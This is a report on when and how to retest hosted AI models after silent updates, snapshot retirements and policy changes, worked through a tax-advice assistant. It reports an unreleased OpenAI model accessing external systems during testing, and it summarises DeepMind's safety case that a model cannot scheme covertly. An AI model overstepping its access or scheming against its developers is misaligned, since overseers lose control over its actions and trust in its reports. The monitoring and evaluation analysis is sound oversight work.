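If the tax firm had pinned Claude Sonnet 4 for its test in June 2025, the snapshot would have lasted through one filing season. Anthropic announced the model's retirement in April 2026 and withdrew it on June 15. The timing is worse for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic will retire on January 22, 2027, around the time the US filing season usually starts. A firm that adopts a snapshot several months after its release has less time to use it.

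Anthropic now promises to keep most of its current models available for at least a year after release, although it calls the dates tentative. It retires old models because keeping them available is costly and complex, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models public again at some point. Until then, outsiders cannot repeat an old test on a retired model, even if they have kept every question and answer. Some OpenAI customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown.

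When a provider retires a pinned model, the replacement can be very different. OpenAI recommends that customers of the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o move to GPT-6 Luna, which it released more than two years later. A customer who accepted every intermediate update would have gone through the same change in smaller steps and could have looked for problems at each one. A customer who pinned has fewer transitions to test but can apply less of its old evidence to the new model.

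*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that tests of a model's visible answers can't guarantee that the model will stay safe and honest after an update, because two models can behave alike in a test and respond differently to the same further training. The tax firm therefore needs to test the new snapshot, however well the old one did.

### Missed corrections and changing standards

A firm that stays with an old snapshot also keeps any errors that the provider has since trained out of newer ones, though it may still receive corrections to the surrounding software, such as OpenAI's repair to image encoding. The firm should therefore read the release notes for newer models even when it has no plans to switch, because a fault corrected in those models may also exist in its own version.

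The model's knowledge also gets older. GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff is April 30, 2026, four months before its release. If OpenAI keeps the model available for 18 months, the median in the table, its newest training data will be about 22 months old when it is retired.

The standard for a good answer can change too. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. In October 2026, it reorganized the document around five values and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Earlier snapshots aren't retrained on the new principles. A firm that grades answers against the Model Spec has to regrade old ones when the document changes, and a snapshot's measured accuracy can fall even though its answers are the same.

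Pinning a snapshot doesn't keep the provider's content policy fixed either. None of the nine developers in the Scorecard ties its policy to a particular model version, so a new policy can prohibit a request, and lead the provider to block it, even for customers who pinned their model a year earlier.

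## Evidence on re-evaluation schedules and triggers

A firm that can't count on its provider to report every change has to decide for itself when to retest. It can retest on fixed dates, set a re-evaluation trigger (a stated event or measured change that obliges someone to retest), or monitor continuously by grading a few live answers every day.

Each design has a weakness. If the tax firm tests every quarter from July 1, its next test falls on October 1, 89 days after the new tax law. A trigger for new tax laws would start a test on July 4 but would miss a silent update. Continuous monitoring could catch both if someone knows the right answers to live requests.

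### How many answers a test needs

With any of these designs, the firm has to grade enough answers to tell a real decline from bad luck. Let p₀ be the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The firm then needs about this many answers:

n = [ (1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% of tests, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the change. To detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92%, the firm needs to check about 380 answers. If an accountant takes five minutes per answer, that is about 32 hours of work.

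Detecting a change in the rate of rare errors takes a far larger sample. To detect a rise in serious errors from 0.1% to 0.2%, the firm needs about 8,000 answers, or some 670 hours of checking. Even then, the accountants would expect to find only 8 serious errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one.

The formula also treats the old rate as exact, but the firm's 95% came from 1,000 questions and has its own margin of error. Accounting for that margin raises the formula's result from 380 to about 700.

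### How often to test

Suppose that changes to a hosted model arrive independently at a rate of λ a year and that the firm tests every T years. If every test catches whatever has changed, the average share of time during which the firm relies on a changed and untested system is

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

Chauvin and colleagues measured an average of 0.86 suspected changes a year on hosted endpoints, and 2.2 a year for the least stable provider. The table uses both rates.

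| Time between tests | 0.86 changes a year, every test catches them | 0.86 changes a year, each test misses a fifth | 2.2 changes a year, every test catches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 33% | 41% | 60% |
| A quarter | 10% | 14% | 23% |
| A month | 3.5% | 5% | 9% |

Going from yearly to quarterly tests removes most of the exposure. Going from quarterly to monthly removes another 6.5 points in the first column but triples the amount of grading. The table gives the time an estimate is unsupported, which is longer than the time it is wrong, because many of these changes may do no harm.

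The calculation assumes that changes last. Anthropic's length limit in Claude Code lasted four days, so a monthly test on a random day would have had a 13% chance of falling within that period. The bug that discarded Claude's reasoning lasted 15 days, so the chance would have been about 49%. A firm worried about short faults needs daily monitoring.

More frequent tests also bring more false alarms. If nothing changes, 12 monthly tests with a 5% false-alarm rate have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

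### Checking results every day

If the firm adds new grades every day and applies an ordinary 5% test to the total each evening, it will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually, because chance gets another opportunity every evening. A sequential test avoids this problem. It works as follows for a fall from 95% to 92%:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each wrong answer, multiply the score by 1.6, because wrong answers are 1.6 times as likely at 92% accuracy (8%) as at 95% (5%).
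3. After each right answer, multiply it by 92/95, or about 0.97.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 20.

While accuracy is still 95%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, since 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 92/95 = 1. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game goes on. The firm can therefore check the score after every answer, and the chance of ever getting a false alarm stays at or below 5%. If accuracy is 92% from the start, the score takes about 390 answers on average to reach 20.

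However, a long good record delays the alarm. After 1,000 answers at 95% accuracy, the score has typically dropped to about 0.001, and the alarm then takes more than 1,200 answers to detect a fall to 92%. Engineers who monitor factories solve this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1, a method called CUSUM. With resets, a false alarm will eventually happen, so the firm chooses how often it will accept one. Setting the alarm at a score of 100 gives roughly one false alarm per 17,000 graded answers and detects a fall to 92% after about 470 answers.

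Grading 380 answers each quarter comes to 1,520 a year. The firm could instead monitor continuously by grading about four answers a day, for roughly the same total.

| Design | Average delay for a fall to 92% | Average delay for a fall to 83.6%, as after the tax law | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly test of 380 answers | 68 days | 46 days | One in 5 years |
| Four answers a day with CUSUM | 113 days | About 3 weeks | One in 11 years |

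On this budget, continuous monitoring detects the large fall sooner than quarterly testing does, but the small one later. A quarterly test collects 380 answers at once, all from after the change, while the daily sample takes months to collect as many. If the firm pays to grade 20 answers a day, almost five times as many, CUSUM detects the small fall in about 24 days and the large one in four or five.

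Under both designs, a change in the requests can also look like a change in the system. When more self-employed customers send requests, average accuracy falls and the score climbs. The alarm is justified, because more customers are getting wrong answers, but the firm has to keep a separate score for each group to find the reason.

### Finding the right answers for live requests

All of these calculations assume that someone has marked each answer right or wrong, but live requests don't come with an answer key as test questions do. Customers can't supply one, because they rarely notice a wrong deduction and their ratings can reward flattery, as with GPT-4o. A letter from the tax agency would be better evidence of an error, but it may arrive many months later.

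A second language model can grade every answer cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Suppose it flags 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. It then flags 9.25% of all answers when accuracy is 95%, and 11.8% when accuracy is 92%. The three-point fall in accuracy raises the flag rate by only about 2.6 points, and the firm needs about 860 graded answers to detect it instead of 380. Grading the extra answers is worthwhile if the grader costs a few cents per answer.

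Tracking the share of answers that a grader model flags will not reveal mistakes that the grader shares with the assistant. If the grader's knowledge of the tax code also predates July 2025, it would mark the old standard deduction as correct, and the share of flagged answers would not change. The grader may also run on a hosted model that changes without notice, so an alarm could result from a change in the grader rather than in the assistant.

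People therefore still have to check some answers. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the grader above flags about 93, of which 45 are wrong. An accountant who checks only the flagged answers finds 90% of the errors by reading less than a tenth of the answers. But people can only know that the share is still 90% if someone also keeps checking a random sample of the answers the grader passed.

The accountants can make mistakes too, especially when nearly everything they read is correct. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether an AI system may operate, would give no credit for human oversight until someone has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload. The tax firm could do the same by adding known wrong answers to the ones the accountants review.

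### What developers' policies require

The largest developers have published rules for when they retest their own models. These rules cover catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, rather than everyday reliability, such as the accuracy of tax advice, but they show which schedules and triggers companies are willing to adopt.

Anthropic reassesses the risks of its models both on a schedule and in response to specific events. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed. If it determines that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater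 risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model itself, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the end of the three-month re-evaluation interval then in force. It said the delay had allowed better testing, and it extended the interval to six months. The delay was trivial, and the account comes from Anthropic's own review, but the fixed date made the lapse clear in a way that a promise to test "regularly" would not have. Anthropic now also promises to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it follows its own procedures, though that review does not cover whether its conclusions about risk are right.

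In its 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. A year later, in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, it promised only to evaluate the most powerful models regularly.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. It repeats the assessment for any later version with meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the case for accepting its risks. Google runs a smaller check after each round of post-training to look for such capabilities. This saves work on minor updates, but Google decides what counts as "meaningful" or "material".

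OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU rules, requires evaluations before deployment. OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. Those conditions could serve as triggers for re-evaluation if someone checks whether they have occurred. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it was improving models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and was building automated evaluations to keep pace.

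An incident can also be a trigger. After an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing, the company paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

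*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Phrases like "as appropriate" made it hard to tell whether a company had kept a commitment, and some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation. The scores cover earlier versions of the policies and rate only what companies wrote, so a company could test more often than it promises.

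### What laws require

California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own published frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A commitment to publish by a certain date is easier to enforce under such a law than a commitment to retest after a "material" change.

The EU AI Act relies mainly on triggers. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or the system's purpose. Providers must also keep monitoring these systems after release.

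Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show compliance with the EU AI Act by signing the EU's code of practice. Signatories have to update their safety report on a model when they have reason to think the report's justification no longer holds. For their most capable models, they also have to send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, including one for models that have not changed. That exception makes sense for a model's capabilities, but under a similar exception, reliability estimates for a tax assistant would not have to be updated when a new law passed or a new group of people started using it.

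Abraham and Bucknall object that rules rarely tie words like "substantial" to a measurable change in behavior. The European Commission gives an indicative threshold for computing power, but it mainly applies to fine-tuning. A new system prompt uses no training compute, so it could never reach such a threshold, however much it changed the answers.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device that uses AI submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan lists the changes the maker intends to make, the tests and acceptance criteria for each, and the risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application if they pass the planned tests. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application.

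In this system, every planned change triggers a test, and the maker sets the pass mark before seeing the result. But the maker has to know about the change in advance. A company that builds a device on a hosted model can plan its own move to a new snapshot, but it can't plan for a change the provider makes without notice.

### Proposals for triggers, gates and expiry dates

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall proposed three kinds of trigger to replace vague terms in the rules. A capability trigger would require a full re-evaluation when a model's benchmark scores or refusals shift beyond a set amount, or when the model gains a dangerous ability. A drift trigger would require the provider to update its documentation when the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts change measurably. A component trigger would require the provider to disclose, within a set time, any change to parts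 such as the system prompt, safety filters, search tools or routing.

Component triggers would have covered most of the faults in Claude Code that came from Anthropic's deliberate changes, such as the length limit, but these triggers require only disclosure. The tax assistant's new instruction to answer at once cut accuracy by eight points, yet under this scheme it would lead to a re-evaluation only if a benchmark showed a large enough shift. Somebody has to run that benchmark to find out, so a capability trigger needs its own testing schedule. Nobody has tested the scheme, and Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative.

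A firm that uses a hosted model can also set its own rules for adopting updates. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that the firm write down what it needs from the model, sort its tests by type of risk, and adopt an update only if every category passes. For a coding assistant, they suggest a pass rate above 95% for database code, perfect formatting for structured data and no security violations. Separate thresholds prevent a gain in one category from hiding a loss in another.

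This is the only recent proposal tested on real models, and the trial was small. Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 prompts and ran each three to five times on seven Claude models through the web interface. Database and login code stayed stable from model to model, while structured data caused more failures. Sonnet 4, for example, wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python.

They also report that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they take as a sign of a silent change. Chance is at least as good an explanation. A model that passes a test 80% of the time will pass three times in a row about half the time, and can still fail on a later try. Likewise, five runs without a security violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 45%.

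Strict thresholds have the opposite problem. If a model formats 99.5% of its outputs correctly and the firm requires a perfect score on 100 outputs, the gate will block it 39% of the time. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition and say the right number of runs is an open question. A firm can partly answer that question with the sample-size formula once it has decided how large a loss it wants to detect. A gate works only for updates that the firm can refuse. After a silent update, the firm can't keep the old version, so it has to switch to a fallback or change its prompts.

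The R-BED framework, from November 2026, sets an end date for every permission to operate a system and for the evidence behind it. A permission can't outlast the hard expiry date of any evidence it depends on. Each piece of evidence also comes with a list of the components it depends on and how strongly it depends on each, and a table specifies what happens when a component changes.

| How strongly the evidence depends on the component | Very small change | Minor change | Major change |
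|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Evidence is invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

This would save the tax firm from repeating everything after each update. A new search tool might invalidate its evidence on recent law but not its evidence on arithmetic. The weakness is that someone has to judge the size of the change. A one-line edit to the system prompt looks very small, so the table would require only a review, even if the edit lowered accuracy by eight points. The table can't be applied to a silent update, because nobody knows there is a change to classify.

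The expiry date is the safeguard for such cases, but Srivastava leaves each organization to set it. The firm could base it on how often endpoints change. At 0.86 changes a year, an endpoint has a 90% chance of being unchanged after about 45 days and an 80% chance after about 95. Srivastava demonstrates the method on an invented refund agent and states that nobody has validated it empirically.

### How long a safety case stays valid

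A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers don't share) because it lacks either the stealth or the awareness of its own situation needed to do so.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers find out how long a safety case is valid and why that period was chosen. The paper is based on a review in which six outside reviewers spent about one day a week on DeepMind's case for three months. Google sets alert thresholds below the critical level of a capability. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the critical level.

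That assumption depends on how fast capabilities grow. Suppose the alert threshold is 60 on some test, the critical level is 80, and scores rise by five points a month. If a model scores just below the threshold, Google has about four months before scores reach the critical level. If scores rise twice as fast, it has about two, and the old testing interval is no longer safe. To account for this, Google may test more often or move the thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small.

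The reviewers also point out that greater awareness of its situation makes a model more useful, so the developer is actively working to create an ability that the safety case relies on the model lacking. They want the case to specify what observed behavior would invalidate it. Such a condition tracks the risk more closely than an expiry date does, but only if someone is looking for the behavior. The reviewers could not establish whether Google used the safety case in deciding to release the model or wrote it purely as research.

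### Objections and replies

One objection to repeated testing is that the questions leak. A firm sends its questions to the provider with every test, other people may post them online, and a later model may learn the answers in training. Suppose a fifth of the firm's questions have leaked and the new model gets all of those right. If its accuracy on unseen questions is 92%, it scores 93.6% on the test, so the measured fall from 95% is 1.4 points instead of 3. The firm would need about 1,600 questions instead of 380 to detect the smaller fall.

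If test questions leak, a pinned snapshot isn't affected, because its weights don't change, but a newer model may have been trained on them. To check for this when comparing the two, the firm can write new questions after the newer model's release. If that model does much better on the old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty, it was probably trained on the old ones.

Adding new questions also helps when a test ages, but it makes results harder to compare over time. If the firm replaces 25% of its questions every three months, it can use the other 75% to check for changes in the system and the new ones to cover changes in use. It also has to record how it ran the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. When more than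 one organization reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of cases. If someone repeats a published test and gets a lower score, the cause may be a different temperature setting rather than a worse model.

Providers may also learn to avoid the triggers. If a rule requires a new evaluation when a single update lowers accuracy by two points, four updates that each lower it by 1.5 points could take accuracy from 95% to 89% without requiring one. This could happen without any intent to cheat. Srivastava's table has the same gap, since many very small changes can add up, and he advises organizations to limit the total change.

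A simple remedy is to compare each version with the last fully evaluated one rather than with its immediate predecessor, as Google does in its checks for new capabilities. Providers could still train for the questions in a known test, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or giving qualified outsiders a private set. They expect this to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. The tax firm faces less of this risk than a regulator does, because a provider with many thousands of customers has little reason to optimize for one customer's private test.

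Rare and severe failures are the hardest to monitor. Detecting that a failure rate has doubled takes 8,000 answers if the original rate was one in 1,000, 80,000 if it was one in 10,000, and eight million if it was one in a million. A firm with 500 requests a day would have to grade every answer for 160 days to detect the doubling at one in 10,000, and for almost 44 years at one in a million. No re-evaluation schedule can shorten these periods, because the firm has too few requests to grade.

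Engineers can use fewer test cases if they test the safeguards separately. Srivastava splits the risk into the chance of a failure and the chance that a failure causes harm despite the safeguards. If about 3,000 answers contain no serious error, the failure rate should be at most 0.1%. If the firm then plants 299 serious errors and a reviewer or filter stops every one, at most 1% should get through. Together, the two tests use roughly 3,300 cases to show a rate of at most about one harmful error in 100,000 answers. A direct test would need 300,000 cases to show the same.

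This works only if the planted errors resemble real ones. The combined confidence may be as low as 90%. A new tax law can also weaken the assistant and the filter at the same time, so it has to trigger a new test of both.
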